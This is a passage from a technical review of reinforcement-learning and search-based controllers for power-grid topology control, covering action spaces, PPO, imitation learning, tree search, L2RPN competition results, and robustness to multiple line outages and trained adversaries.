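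The best learned controllers can keep a grid of 14 substations running for almost the whole simulated month, as long as no line fails without warning. On larger grids, controllers trained by standard methods last for days. Search programs that involve no learning have often done about as well.

### How many actions there are

For a substation with two busbars, Marchesini and colleagues give the number of configurations as

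$$N = 2^{N_{lines}+N_g+N_l-1} - 2^{N_g+N_l} - 1$$

where the three counts are its lines, generators and loads. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 2⁶ − 2³ − 1, or 55, configurations. The first term leaves out mirror images, and the others are meant to remove arrangements that leave a generator or load on a busbar without a line.

Counting those arrangements directly gives a slightly different answer. Three of the seven elements are not lines, so there are 2³ − 1, or 7, ways to put one or more of them on a busbar without a line. That leaves 57 configurations. Van der Sar and colleagues subtract (2³ − 1), so the other version probably left out the brackets. The error doesn't matter in practice because the first term is much larger.

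Each additional element roughly doubles the number of possible arrangements at a substation. A substation with 17 elements has 65,536 arrangements before any exclusions. On the 36-substation grid, one substation of similar size accounts for about 97% of the 66,978 actions in the largest set.

A laptop simulating 1,220 steps per second could test all 72,461 single-step actions on a 118-substation grid in about a minute, but testing every sequence of two actions would take 50 days. Longer sequences matter because a controller may reconfigure only one substation per step, and relieving an overload sometimes takes changes at several.

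### The usual design

Most controllers combine a trained neural network with hand-written rules. Suppose a controller is set to act when any line exceeds 95% of its limit, and one line reaches 97%. The network scores a few hundred switching actions at substations. The controller simulates the ten with the highest scores and carries out the one that reduces the highest line loading the most, say to 88%. Some hours later, when demand has fallen and every line is below 80%, the controller applies a separate rule to return the substation to its original layout.

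Designers shorten the list of actions before training. According to van der Sar and colleagues, they usually keep between 0.3 and 1.6% of the substation switching actions on the 36-substation grid, and between 0.4 and 2.8% on the 118-substation grid. The most common method is to run a greedy search through many scenarios and keep the actions it chooses most often. The search simulates every action one step ahead and picks the one that gives the lowest maximum loading. One team used this method to reduce about 66,800 actions to 208.

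This method can discard actions that are useful only in combination with others, and is likely to discard those that help only after a rare pair of outages, because the search will seldom have needed them. A more cautious method keeps only layouts in which every busbar in use has at least two lines, so that losing one line cannot cut off the busbar. The substation with seven elements would keep 25 of its 57 configurations. But on the 36-substation grid, this still leaves nearly 66,000 actions.

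The loading threshold keeps the controller from interfering with a healthy grid. Designers have set it anywhere from 60 to 100% of the limit, with an average of 93%. The threshold can affect performance more than the training does. Van der Sar and colleagues trained controllers with a threshold of 95%, then changed only the threshold in the test. The controllers survived 67% of the time steps at a threshold of 99% and 58% at 95%. At 80%, where they acted more readily, they survived only 7%, compared with 21% for doing nothing.

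Other rules reconnect lines as soon as the simulator allows and restore the original layout when loadings are low, because designers assume that a grid is most robust with its lines in service and its substations in their normal configuration. The winner of the 2022 competition also enforced a minimum time between restorations, to keep the grid from alternating between two layouts. If no switching action removes the overload, many controllers fall back on redispatch, which an ordinary optimisation program often calculates.

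### Training by trial and error

The most common training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which 11 of the 26 controllers in the survey use. It starts with a policy that chooses almost at random, runs it through many scenarios, and records each observation, action and reward. A second neural network learns to predict the total future reward from each situation. An action's advantage, written A, is the total reward that followed it minus the total this network predicted. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

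Large changes based on a few lucky runs can ruin a policy, so PPO limits each update. It maximises the average of

$$\min\big(r A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{new}(a\mid o)}{\pi_{old}(a\mid o)}$$

where r is the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and the clip function keeps r within ε of 1. Suppose the policy opened a certain line with a probability of 10%, and this turned out better than expected. With ε at 0.2, the formula gives no further credit for raising the probability above 12%. The program then collects new runs with the updated policy and repeats the process.

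The result depends on the reward and on how far ahead the controller looks. One widely used reward is 2 − ρ when the highest loading ρ is below 0.95, and 2 − 2ρ otherwise. It drops from 1.06 at a loading of 94% to 0.08 at 96%, which strongly favors staying below 95%. Training also multiplies later rewards by a discount factor for every step of delay. Marchesini and colleagues tried several factors and chose 0.9, which gives a reward an hour later 28% of its full weight and a reward a day later almost none. Van der Sar and colleagues used 0.99, which gives weights of 89% and 6%. Neither setting does much to encourage preparing in the morning for the next day's peak.

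Another family of methods, deep Q-learning (DQN), estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It can learn from old runs as well as new ones, but it has mostly done worse than PPO on these grids.

### Copying a search program

Random exploration wastes a lot of training time, because most switching actions make things worse. Imitation learning starts from examples instead. A search program plays through many scenarios, and a neural network learns to predict which action the program chose in each situation. The network can then choose an action in milliseconds without running the search.

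The runner-up in one of the 2020 competitions used a four-stage version of this, which many later teams adopted:

1. A "Teacher" searches through all the actions and keeps the ones it uses most.
2. A "Tutor" plays scenarios greedily with this shorter list.
3. A "Junior" network learns to copy the Tutor.
4. A "Senior" network starts as a copy of the Junior and improves through PPO.

A later version added a Teacher that tests each action together with the loss of each line on a list, and favors actions that keep loadings low even then. This lengthened the action list from 208 to 508. The controller's score in that competition's 36-substation task rose from 46.9 to 49.1, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and finishing every scenario scores 80. Part of this small gain may have come from other changes the designers made at the same time, including a rule for restoring the original layout.

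A network trained by imitation can make a small mistake that takes the grid into a state the search program never reached. It has no example to follow there, so it is likely to make another mistake. This weakness matters for multiple outages. Designers can reduce it by letting the network control the test grid, using the search program to choose actions for the resulting states, and training the network on those choices too.

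Ordinary imitation also treats every action except the chosen one as equally wrong. If the best action leaves a maximum loading of 91% and the next best leaves 92%, the neural network learns to avoid the second action as strongly as one that blacks out the grid. A 2025 method gives the neural network a label for every action, based on the resulting loadings. Van der Sar and colleagues report that it outperformed the leading reinforcement-learning controllers on a 118-substation grid without using reinforcement learning itself.

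### Networks that follow the grid's layout

A standard neural network receives the state of the grid as a fixed list of numbers and has to learn from examples which lines connect to which substations. When the controller splits a substation, the numbers keep their places in the list but their physical relationships change. A graph neural network uses the connections directly. Each layer updates a node i from its own data and that of its neighbours, for example by

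$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j\Big)$$

where h is the list of numbers describing a node, N(i) is the set of nodes connected to it, W₁ and W₂ are trained weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The same weights apply at every node, so the network can process a layout that it never met in training.

Van der Sar and colleagues summarise tests of imitation learning on a grid with 14 substations, in which graph networks generalised better than standard networks. However, each layer of a graph network passes information only one connection further. With three layers, a node receives nothing from equipment four connections away, even though a line outage can change flows much farther away.

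Designers can also shrink the network's output. The winner of the first 2020 competition trained a network to output a target layout rather than a score for every possible configuration. For a substation with 17 elements, this takes 16 outputs instead of more than 65,000.

Another way to handle a large grid is to divide the decision among several agents. One agent might choose a substation and another might choose its configuration, or regional agents might each propose an action and a central agent might choose among them. In a 2025 test on a grid with 14 substations, greedy regional agents with a learned coordinator did particularly well. Regions are harder to draw on larger grids because an action in one region can overload a line in another.

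### Looking several steps ahead

Tree search explores sequences of actions rather than single actions. The version researchers use for grids comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) studied this version at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in *Learning to Run Power Networks*.

Their search begins when a line exceeds 98% of its limit. The program simulates an action, moves forward to the next moment when a line is above the threshold, and tries another action there. It builds a tree of such critical moments, with up to 250 simulations per decision. At each branching point, it follows the action with the highest value of

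$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here Q is the average reward found so far after taking action a in state s, P is the probability that the trained network gives the action, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried action A 15 times and action B once. If A has a Q of 0.8 and a P of 0.5, its total is 0.925. If B has a Q of 0.6 and a P of 0.3, its total is 1.2, so the search tries B next, although A has the higher average reward so far.

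The action that leads to the longest survival in the tree becomes a training example for the network. As the network improves, its probabilities should direct later searches towards better actions. Zetto and colleagues do not say whether the simulated futures use forecasts or the scenario's own later data. In the basic setup, the search counts an overload as solved after 200 quiet steps, or nearly 17 hours, which is a long time to forecast accurately.

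### The competitions, 2019 to 2023

Van der Sar and colleagues report that the L2RPN competitions began in 2019 with a 14-substation grid, using a predecessor of Grid2Op, and reached 118 substations in 2020. They also note that some highly placed teams never documented their methods.

| Competition | Grid | Winner | Best known placing without a learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 substations | Two reinforcement-learning controllers, one with imitation and simulation | None |
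| Spring 2020 | 36, with maintenance | Reinforcement learning with a graph network | None |
| Summer 2020, robustness | 36, with an opponent | Network that proposes actions for simulation | None |
| Summer 2020, adaptability | 118, with more renewables | Same team | Second: expert system testing 200 actions |
| 2021 | 36, with an opponent and alarms | 2020 winner's network, with added rules and redispatch | Second: greedy search over 208 actions |
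| 2022 | 118, with an opponent and batteries | Tree search with redispatch | Second: greedy search over 314 actions, with optimisation |
| 2023 | Same task as 2022 | Imitation and PPO, with optimisation | None |

One of the 2019 winners introduced both the loading threshold and the simulation of the network's top choices. The other used only its network, which was trained gradually, at first on a grid where overloaded lines never tripped. The team that won both parts of the summer 2020 competition trained its network by evolution, trying many random variations of the weights and moving towards those that did best.

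In 2022, third place went to a program that drew 1,000 random combinations of line switching and redispatch whenever the grid was in danger and used the best one. The runners-up that year also tried reinforcement learning but could not get it to beat their search. In 2023, the winning team, from the company La Javaness, and the second-placed team, from Artelys, both used PPO and imitation learning for switching and a conventional optimisation program for the generators.

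### Results on 14 substations

Zetto et al. and van der Sar et al. both tested controllers on a 14-substation grid, using month-long scenarios of 8,064 steps. Both groups kept these scenarios out of training, at least for their main controllers. The table gives the average share of the month survived.

| Controller | Zetto and colleagues | Van der Sar and colleagues, no opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10.5% | 20.9% |
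| Basic DQN | 1.1% | Not tested |
| PPO, redispatch only | 20.7% | Not tested |
| PPO, switching, basic version | 40.3% | 87.3% |
| PPO, switching, improved version | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| Tree search, original reward | 92.8% | Not tested |
| Tree search, survival reward | 98.4% | Not tested |
| Greedy search | Not tested | 100% |

The columns are not directly comparable. With no control actions, the grid lasted twice as long in the second set of tests, so those scenarios were probably easier. The basic version of PPO in the second column also included a loading threshold and a rule for reconnecting lines. Raising that threshold from 95 to 99%, in both training and testing, accounts for the whole improvement from 87.3 to 97.1%.

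Zetto and colleagues conclude that tree search with a survival reward effectively solves this benchmark. But they describe no opponent or other unplanned outages, and the standard 14-substation environments do not include an opponent. Their controllers had to manage congestion from changing demand and generation, and the grid lost lines only if the controller opened them or let them overload. A score of 98.4% on this task therefore does not show how well a controller handles N-k contingencies. When van der Sar and colleagues added an opponent to their grid, the basic PPO controller's survival fell from 87% to about 5%.

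The first-column scores for tree search and the best PPO are also peaks. Zetto and colleagues took each run's highest average during training and averaged these over four runs. This favours methods whose performance fluctuates, because anyone deploying a controller has to choose one version without knowing how it will do on future scenarios.

The survival reward gives 1 for every step the grid stays up and 0 for a collapse or an illegal action. With this reward, the tree search kept the grid up for an average of 7,937 steps, compared with 7,486 for the original AlphaZero reward and 4,484 for a reward that combined several goals. The original reward falls by 39% for each line out of service. Zetto and colleagues suggest that such penalties can steer the search away from the one action that would save the grid.

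Their other comparisons are less certain. Controllers given only line loadings learned faster than those given all observations, but their peaks were nearly the same, at 7,340 and 7,287 steps. What appears to be the same basic setup peaked at 7,486 steps in one comparison, 7,340 in another and about 7,250 in a third, so differences of 200 steps may be due to chance.

Tree search needed about 40 million training steps, while the best version of PPO needed roughly 100,000. The counts may not be comparable, because van der Sar and colleagues, who designed that version of PPO, count only the steps at which the controller was active.

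### Results on larger grids

Marchesini and colleagues used PPO to train controllers on grids of three sizes, with 50 switching actions to choose from. They compared three versions: one chose an action at every step, one did nothing while all lines were below 95% of their limits, and one used those periods to restore the grid's original layout. They also used PPO to train controllers that adjusted generators instead of switching. Each score is the share of the month that the grid survived.

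| Grid | Switching, acts at every step | Switching, idles below 95% | Switching, restores layout below 95% | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 36, with an opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 118, no opponent | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 118, with an opponent and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The controller that idled survived almost the whole month on the 14-substation grid, but only about four to five days on the larger grids. When it also restored the layout, it did slightly worse on the small grid but survived between five and eight days on the larger ones. On the 118-substation grids, the controller that acted at every step did worse with an opponent than without one, while the other three did better. The two environments also differ in other ways, including their batteries, so these results don't show that outages help.

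PPO did better with switching than with redispatch on 14 substations, but on the larger grids, when it acted at every step, it did better with redispatch. Zetto and colleagues take the 14-substation result as confirmation that switching is the superior tool, which the results on the larger grids do not support. These comparisons mostly measure how easily a standard algorithm learns each kind of action, not how much each kind could do for the grid.

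The low scores on larger grids probably underestimate what learned controllers can do. Marchesini and colleagues limited each training run to 48 hours on ordinary processors, and the versions with rules completed fewer steps in that time. They tested standard algorithms without imitation, tree search or simulation of the top choices, all of which competition teams had found useful. Their scores are averages from the end of training, when the policy may still have been exploring. They report no scores for doing nothing or for greedy search on these grids, so readers can't tell how much training improved performance.

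More elaborate controllers have improved gradually. Van der Sar and colleagues report that a controller trained with imitation and PPO kept the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition running for an average of 1,160 steps, or four days. In 2024 its designers recorded the complete grid layouts that had proved safe after disturbances and let the controller move the grid towards one of the 500 most common. This raised the average to 1,436 steps, or five days.

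### Whether the learning helps

In a comparison by van der Sar and colleagues on a 14-substation grid without an opponent, greedy search did better than every PPO controller. It completed all the scenarios, while the basic PPO controller completed 79%. In the competitions, programs without a learned policy for choosing actions have come second three times but never won. Most of the winners combined a learned policy with simulation and hand-written rules, so it is unclear from the placings how much learning contributed.

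Zetto and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the trained network's guidance from the tree search. The unguided search peaked at 7,220 steps, compared with about 7,250 for the guided search, and needed less training. They suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in search and physics-based rules than in the learned policy.

In the survey's tests, both the greedy program and PPO were fast enough for a decision every five minutes, though the usual objection to search is that it is too slow for large grids. The greedy program took 370 milliseconds per decision to try 133 actions, and PPO took 2 milliseconds. At the same speed per action, trying 2,000 actions, as the 2022 winner did, would take under six seconds, though each simulation takes longer on a larger grid. Speed matters more when an operator wants to run the controller through thousands of possible scenarios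 for the next day, or to test each action against many outages. Checking all 72,461 actions on a 118-substation grid against the loss of each of its 186 lines would take about three hours at 1,220 simulations per second.

Designers can also speed up search without learning by shortening the action list, as the runners-up in 2021 and 2022 did. Unlike a fixed list, a trained network can rank different actions first in different states of the grid, which allows a longer list for the same number of simulations. Van der Sar and colleagues also report that some networks trained to copy a greedy search have done better than the search while taking less time.

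The comparison of guided and unguided search is weak evidence about this benefit because the grid was so small. It had 203 actions, and the search could run up to 250 simulations per decision, enough to try every action once without guidance. On a 118-substation grid with its full action list, 250 simulations would cover only about 0.3% of the actions for one step, so the choice of which to try would matter far more. A fair test would compare the trained ranking with a simple rule on such a grid, using the same search, action list and number of simulations.

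## How do learned controllers perform when several lines fail?

Researchers usually test controllers by removing one line at a time, and even this often brings down the simulated grid. Two controllers that had won L2RPN competitions survived less than nine hours on average when an opponent disconnected a random line about every four hours. There is less evidence on several simultaneous losses. In one study, a controller reportedly survived almost every loss of five lines, but the figures conflict with the simulator's rules. In another, a controller that acted after two to four lines had failed shortened the cascades but only slightly reduced the loss of supply.

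### One to five lines out on a small grid

Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a controller on every possible set of one to five lost lines. They used a Grid2Op grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. They made the task harder by raising the loading by 25% and adding an opponent that acted at every step.

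The controller contains two policies, both trained with PPO. A graph neural network first condenses the grid's state into 128 numbers. A "general" policy acts while every line is below a set loading, and a larger "critical" policy takes over when any line exceeds it. The reward grows with survival time and falls with each heavily loaded line. It also favours doing nothing, because Peter and Korkali found that cautious controllers lasted longer.

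The controller was compared only with an uncontrolled grid. In the table, the two columns of averages are the paper's results, and the last two columns are calculations that help check them.

| Lines lost at the start | Possible sets | Average without controller | Average with controller | Failed runs that would give this average | Sets that cut off one particular generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
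| 1 | 20 | 70.20 | 95.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 190 | 37.45 | 98.97 | 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 15.28 | 99.05 | 11 | 171 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 4.56 | 99.13 | 43 | 969 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 0.93 | 99.11 | 141 | 3,876 |

The averages are numbers of time steps survived, according to Peter and Korkali's formula. They can't be percentages of sets survived, because with 20 sets any percentage would be a multiple of 5. The figures fit runs that stopped after 100 steps, or eight hours and 20 minutes. If every failed run lasted two steps and every other run lasted 100, the failure counts in the table reproduce all five averages to two decimal places. For single losses, one failure gives (19 × 100 + 2)/20 = 95.10.

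It is odd that a controller should do better with five lines out than with one, and the grid's layout makes it odder. In the standard 14-bus network, a single branch connects one of the generators to everything else. This is presumably still true of Peter and Korkali's modified version, which has the same number of lines. Grid2Op by default ends a run when a generator loses its connection, and *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (Ramapuram Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues, 2021) describes the same rule in Grid2Op's predecessor. If that branch fails, rerouting cannot help because the generator has no second path.

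The single-line result, one failure among 20 losses, matches this rule. The 19 of 190 pairs that include the branch that caused that failure should then fail too, but the average for pairs implies at most two failures. A quarter of the five-line sets also include that branch, so the five-line average should be at most 75.5 steps, but the reported average is 99.11.

The results without a controller would be hard to explain even if the simulator let runs continue without the generator. With five lines out, the uncontrolled grid lasted 0.93 steps on average, so many of these runs must have ended before completing one step. A controller can respond only to a state it has observed, and by default it may switch one line and reconfigure one substation per step. It would have had to prevent collapse in thousands of runs where the grid otherwise failed before the controller could act.

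The published description of the opponent can't be quite right either. As described, the opponent disconnects every line loaded above a threshold at each step. If no line is above the threshold, it disconnects every line it may attack, which in this study was all 20. A lightly loaded grid would therefore lose every line at once, and no controller could survive that.

One possible explanation is Grid2Op's default limit of one line switch per step. If the test program submitted the initial outages as an ordinary action, Grid2Op would carry out a single disconnection but reject an action that opened two or more lines, and the grid would start intact. This would explain why the controller did worst with one line out and better, and equally well, with any larger number. It would not explain why the results without a controller got worse with each additional loss, unless the two sets of runs started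 differently. This is a guess, and settling it would require rerunning the code. Until then, the 99-step averages are not good evidence that the controller can handle N-k contingencies.

The study would provide little evidence about cascades even if the averages were correct. Peter and Korkali report that cascading outages were "exceedingly rare" in these tests, because the opponent and the heavy loading often caused the whole system to fail in one step. Their more instructive finding is that a controller trained to minimise cascading failures would often let one catastrophic failure end the run quickly, which kept further failures from accumulating. They went back to rewarding the controller for survival.

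### Stopping a cascade that has begun

Zhou and colleagues tested their controller on cascades that begin with two to four lines out on the 118-bus grid. They chose many of these initial outages to match patterns that recur in historical records, such as the loss of several lines that meet at one substation. They built their simulator on Grid2Op but replaced its overload rules with random tripping, which becomes more likely as the loading rises. The simulator also lets islands survive and sheds load where generation falls short, so a run can end with part of the demand still supplied, which Grid2Op's defaults do not allow.

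After each round of failures, the controller may open one line that is still in service, or do nothing. Opening a working line can keep others from tripping. Suppose 300 MW flows between two substations, with 200 MW on a direct line rated at 320 MW and 100 MW on a detour of three lines in series, each rated at 80 MW. Each detour line is at 125% of its limit, which gives it a 50% chance of tripping in each round under this simulator's rule. If the controller does nothing, an average of 1.7 of the three lines will have tripped by the time the detour stops carrying power. If the controller opens one of them first, all 300 MW moves to the direct line, which stays within its limit, and the other two detour lines remain in service.

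Zhou and colleagues first trained the policy to do nothing, then improved it with PPO. They reasoned that a cascade without intervention is the same as one under a policy that always does nothing, so training should start from that policy rather than a random one. They also prevented the controller from choosing lines that were already out. With these two changes, it learned faster than with standard PPO.

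In a test on 1,000 cascades with random starting conditions, the controller clearly reduced the number of rounds and the number of lines lost compared with no intervention, but only slightly reduced load shedding. The results are reported as curves, without an overall percentage. The controller usually did nothing, and when it acted, it relied mainly on a small group of lines. Engineers could therefore begin by installing fast automatic switches on just those lines.

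The reward explains the small effect on customers. The controller loses 1 point for each further round and about 1 point for each lost line. For load shedding, it loses points equal to the share of demand lost in that round, which is at most 1. Cutting off half of all customers is therefore penalized about half as much as losing one line. A separate penalty of 100 points applies if the power flow has no solution. A reward that gave more weight to demand might produce a more useful controller, though the controller might also need other actions, such as redispatch. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their controller with a search that simulates opening each line and picks the best, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

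Two older studies trained controllers against simpler kinds of cascade. *Power Grid Cascading Failure Mitigation by Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, 2021) used a modified 118-bus grid with 177 lines and up to three stages of failure. Each stage begins with a disturbance such as the loss of a line. An optimisation program then adjusts generator output and sheds load if necessary, and lines over their limits may trip. The stage ends when the grid settles or collapses.

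The learned controller sets only the line limit that the optimisation program must respect, which can range from 0.8 to 1.25 times normal. The program may find no solution if the limit is too strict, and may leave the grid so heavily loaded that the next stage brings it down if the limit is too loose. In one example from Zhu, a run failed in its second stage. The number of overloaded lines fell from four to two, stayed at two, and then rose to three, ten and 20 before the power flow had no solution.

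Zhu's controller avoided collapse in 78.00% of episodes with a small neural network and 78.07% with a deeper one. Zhu does not report the survival rate with the limit fixed at its normal value, so the controller may have improved survival a great deal or not at all. The two networks were trained by different methods, and their nearly identical results are consistent with a small effect. Zhu also describes no separate test set, and counts a run as a success even if the optimisation program shed load to avoid collapse.

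Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues dealt with cascades that begin with ordinary congestion. In one example on a 14-substation grid, an overloaded line trips and a second follows two steps later. One step after that, two more lines, loaded to 312% and 174% of their limits, trip together and cut off part of the grid.

A controller in training learns little from such runs because they end so soon. Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues therefore introduced the tripping rules gradually. At first, overloaded lines never tripped, although the reward still penalised the overload. Next, a line tripped only after 15 steps at more than twice its limit. Finally, they applied the simulator's normal rules, under which a line trips after three steps of overload, or immediately if it exceeds 150% of its limit. The controller moved to the next stage once it lasted more than 1,000 of the 2,000 steps in at least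 half of its 50 training scenarios.

The gradually trained controller completed 120 of 150 test weeks. A controller trained under the normal rules from the start completed only a few, and most of its runs ended within 500 steps. The gradually trained controller also did better than a greedy search. That advantage may not have lasted, since greedy search completed every scenario in a later test by van der Sar and colleagues on a grid of the same size, though with a different simulator and scenarios. Gradual training seems more likely to remain useful, because it gives the controller experience of the badly overloaded states that matter in a cascade.

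### Opponents that remove one line at a time

The opponent in the summer 2020 robustness competition was fairly mild. According to *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020), once a day, at a random time, it removed one of ten lines on the 36-substation grid for four hours. It was more likely to choose a line that was carrying more than its usual load. The ten lines were the same ones that went out for maintenance, so competitors already had experience of losing them.

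The opponent removed lines one at a time, so several were out together only when separate outages overlapped. It could not attack the other 49 lines on the grid.

On both tasks, Omnes and colleagues ran two simple baselines, three entries from this competition, and one entry from the spring competition, which had no opponent. Doing nothing scores 0, completing a scenario scores 80, and low operating costs can raise the score to 100.

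| Controller | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet, summer entry | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| binbinchen, summer entry | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| lujixiang, summer entry | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| zenghsh3, spring entry | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Only reconnects lines | 25.8 | 10.8 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

The spring entry lost two thirds of its score when it faced the opponent, while the best summer entry lost 14%. This suggests that training against an opponent helped, but the teams also used different designs, and Omnes and colleagues acknowledge that one spring entry is too few to settle the question.

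They then tested whether the controllers kept the grid ready for the loss of a line or only reacted well afterwards. They ran the controllers without an opponent and, at every step, simulated the loss of each of the ten lines. A loss counted as safe if no line became overloaded before the controller could respond. The worst two of the ten results received 95% of the weight, so a grid that could withstand only eight of the losses would score about 5% of the maximum.

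The entry rl_agnet did clearly best on this measure. For each of the ten lines, its grid was less likely to become overloaded than the grid run by the controller that only reconnects lines. The other two summer entries did about as well as that simple controller, despite their much higher competition scores. They had probably learned to repair the grid after a loss but not to prepare for one. This is a serious weakness if a second line can fail before the controller finishes responding to the first. In several scenarios with heavy demand, none of the controllers kept the grid secure for long.

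In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) replaced the fixed opponent with a trained one. They used PPO to train an adversary whose reward was the negative of the controller's, so it learned which line to disconnect in each state to do the most harm. The adversary could attack every 50 steps (about every four hours). It could disconnect only about a sixth of the lines, and the researchers excluded any line whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

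The tests covered the winners of the spring and summer 2020 competitions, and each run on the larger grid lasted at most 864 steps, or three days. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout. The three columns use different environments, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Opponent | Spring winner, 14 substations | Spring winner, 36 substations | Summer winner, 36 substations |
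|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random line | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random, favouring heavily loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Trained adversary | 160 | 35 | 7 |

In most runs, the trained adversary caused a blackout with a single attack, which disconnected one line from a list that already excluded the most dangerous ones. The summer winner had completed every scenario when there were no attacks and had come first in a competition with an opponent, but it lasted only 35 minutes on average against this adversary.

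The ranking of controllers can also change under attack. In tests without an opponent, the winner of the spring competition survived 790 steps and the third-placed controller survived 451. Against an adversary trained on the winner, the winner survived 18 steps and the third-placed controller survived 98. That training explains part of the reversal, but an adversary trained on a basic DQN controller also hurt the winner more, cutting its survival from 790 to 444 steps, compared with a drop from 451 to 409 for the third-placed controller. Pan and colleagues suggest that the third-placed controller may be more robust because it chooses between the actions of two separate policies.

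These 2021 results concern controllers built in 2020. Later competition winners may be more robust because they added conventional optimisation of generators and, in one case, tree search. Training with PPO alone is not enough, since van der Sar and colleagues' basic PPO controller also failed early once they added an opponent.

### Training against a stronger opponent

Pan and colleagues next used their adversary to improve the spring winner. They trained the controller for 100 rounds without attacks, then for another 100 against an adversary that no longer changed. Attacks from the first round made training difficult. They repeated the process with the two random opponents and tested every version against every opponent, again for at most 864 steps.

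| Trained against | No attacks | Random line | Random, favouring loaded lines | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random line | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Trained adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against random line losses helped a little against random losses and not at all against the trained adversary. Training against the adversary lowered operating costs and improved survival in every test. In the test without attacks, the adversary-trained version was the only one to avoid a blackout in every scenario. Random training probably helped less because random attacks seldom hit the lines whose loss is most dangerous.

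Pan and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing how two versions of the controller responded to the same attack, which took out one line. The ordinary version left another line overloaded one step later. The overload spread to several lines within six steps, and a blackout soon followed. The version trained against the adversary redistributed the flow after one step and kept the grid running.

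Even so, the improved controller survived an average of only 333 steps against the trained adversary, or about 28 hours of the three-day test. Pan and colleagues do not report training a new adversary against the improved controller. The controller may have learned to defend the lines that the original adversary tended to attack, and a new adversary could target different weak points. Pan's team considered training the controller and adversary in alternation but left it for later work, because other researchers had found that this converged slowly and did not produce more robust controllers.

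The choice of reward can also help. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) trained controllers on three goals, including staying close to the original layout and switching less often. With up to two random line losses a day, these controllers lasted almost 40% longer than controllers trained on one common reward, and with up to four, the advantage fell to 24%. The researchers selected the multi-goal policies by how long they survived, which may account for some of the difference. But the result agrees with the RL2Grid tests, in which PPO controllers lasted longer on larger grids when they restored the original layout during quiet periods.

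### When the measurements are wrong

A controller can also fail because it receives false measurements of the grid. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) tested an L2RPN controller with falsified measurements in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*. Its average reward fell from 202.38 to 42.14, and its average survival fell from about 18 steps to five. Random errors did much less harm, with an average reward of 168.8 and survival of about 14 steps.

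The controller was weak. Even with correct measurements it lasted only an hour and a half on average, and the results varied enormously from run to run. The test is therefore little guide to how much a competition winner's performance would drop. Chen and colleagues suggest that the controller was sensitive partly because it gave its best few actions almost equal scores, so a small change in the inputs could alter its choice. The shorter survival shows that these actions were not all good. If they had been, switching between them need not have been dangerous.

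False readings also occur without an attacker, as they did on two transformers during the 2011 blackout in the US Southwest. A test that removes lines but leaves every measurement correct gives the controller better information than it might have in a real cascade.

### Outages that were missing from training

No training programme can include every combination of outages, so a controller must handle some that were not in its training. In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) tested controllers on unfamiliar outages in a 14-substation grid, though with only one outage at a time. They trained neural networks to copy two search programs, a greedy search and an "N-1 agent" that looks for the action that minimises the maximum loading after the loss of any one line.

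De Jong and colleagues trained the networks on examples from the full grid and from six versions of it, each with a different line out. They chose these six lines because greedy search could operate the grid well without them. They kept outages of two other lines out of the training data and used them to test how well the networks generalised.

De Jong and colleagues compared a standard neural network with two kinds of graph network. In the usual graph, two elements of a substation are neighbours only if they are on the same busbar, so a controller deciding whether to move a line to the other busbar gets no direct information about what is already there. Their improved graph adds connections between elements on different busbars of the same substation and marks them as a different type.

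With familiar outages, the standard network chose the same action as the search program in 77% of cases, and the improved graph network did so in 79%. With the two unfamiliar outages, agreement fell to 35% for the standard network but only to 65% for the graph network. A graph network trained on those two outages reached 81%, so the graph design prevented much of the drop but did not fully substitute for training on them.

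Whether the grid survives matters more than whether the networks agree with a search program. De Jong and colleagues also let the networks operate the grid for single days, while an opponent removed a random line twice a day for four hours each time. The table gives the percentage of days completed.

| Controller | No outages | Familiar outages | Unfamiliar outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 59.8 | 46.6 | 54.2 |
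| Greedy search | 99.7 | 81.8 | 86.3 |
| N-1 search | 100 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Standard network | 96.3 | 86.3 | 83.7 |
| Improved graph network | 96.7 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| Graph network, with each action simulated first | 99.4 | 90.9 | 91.5 |
| Graph network, with N-1 search during overloads | 100 | 95.1 | 95.4 |

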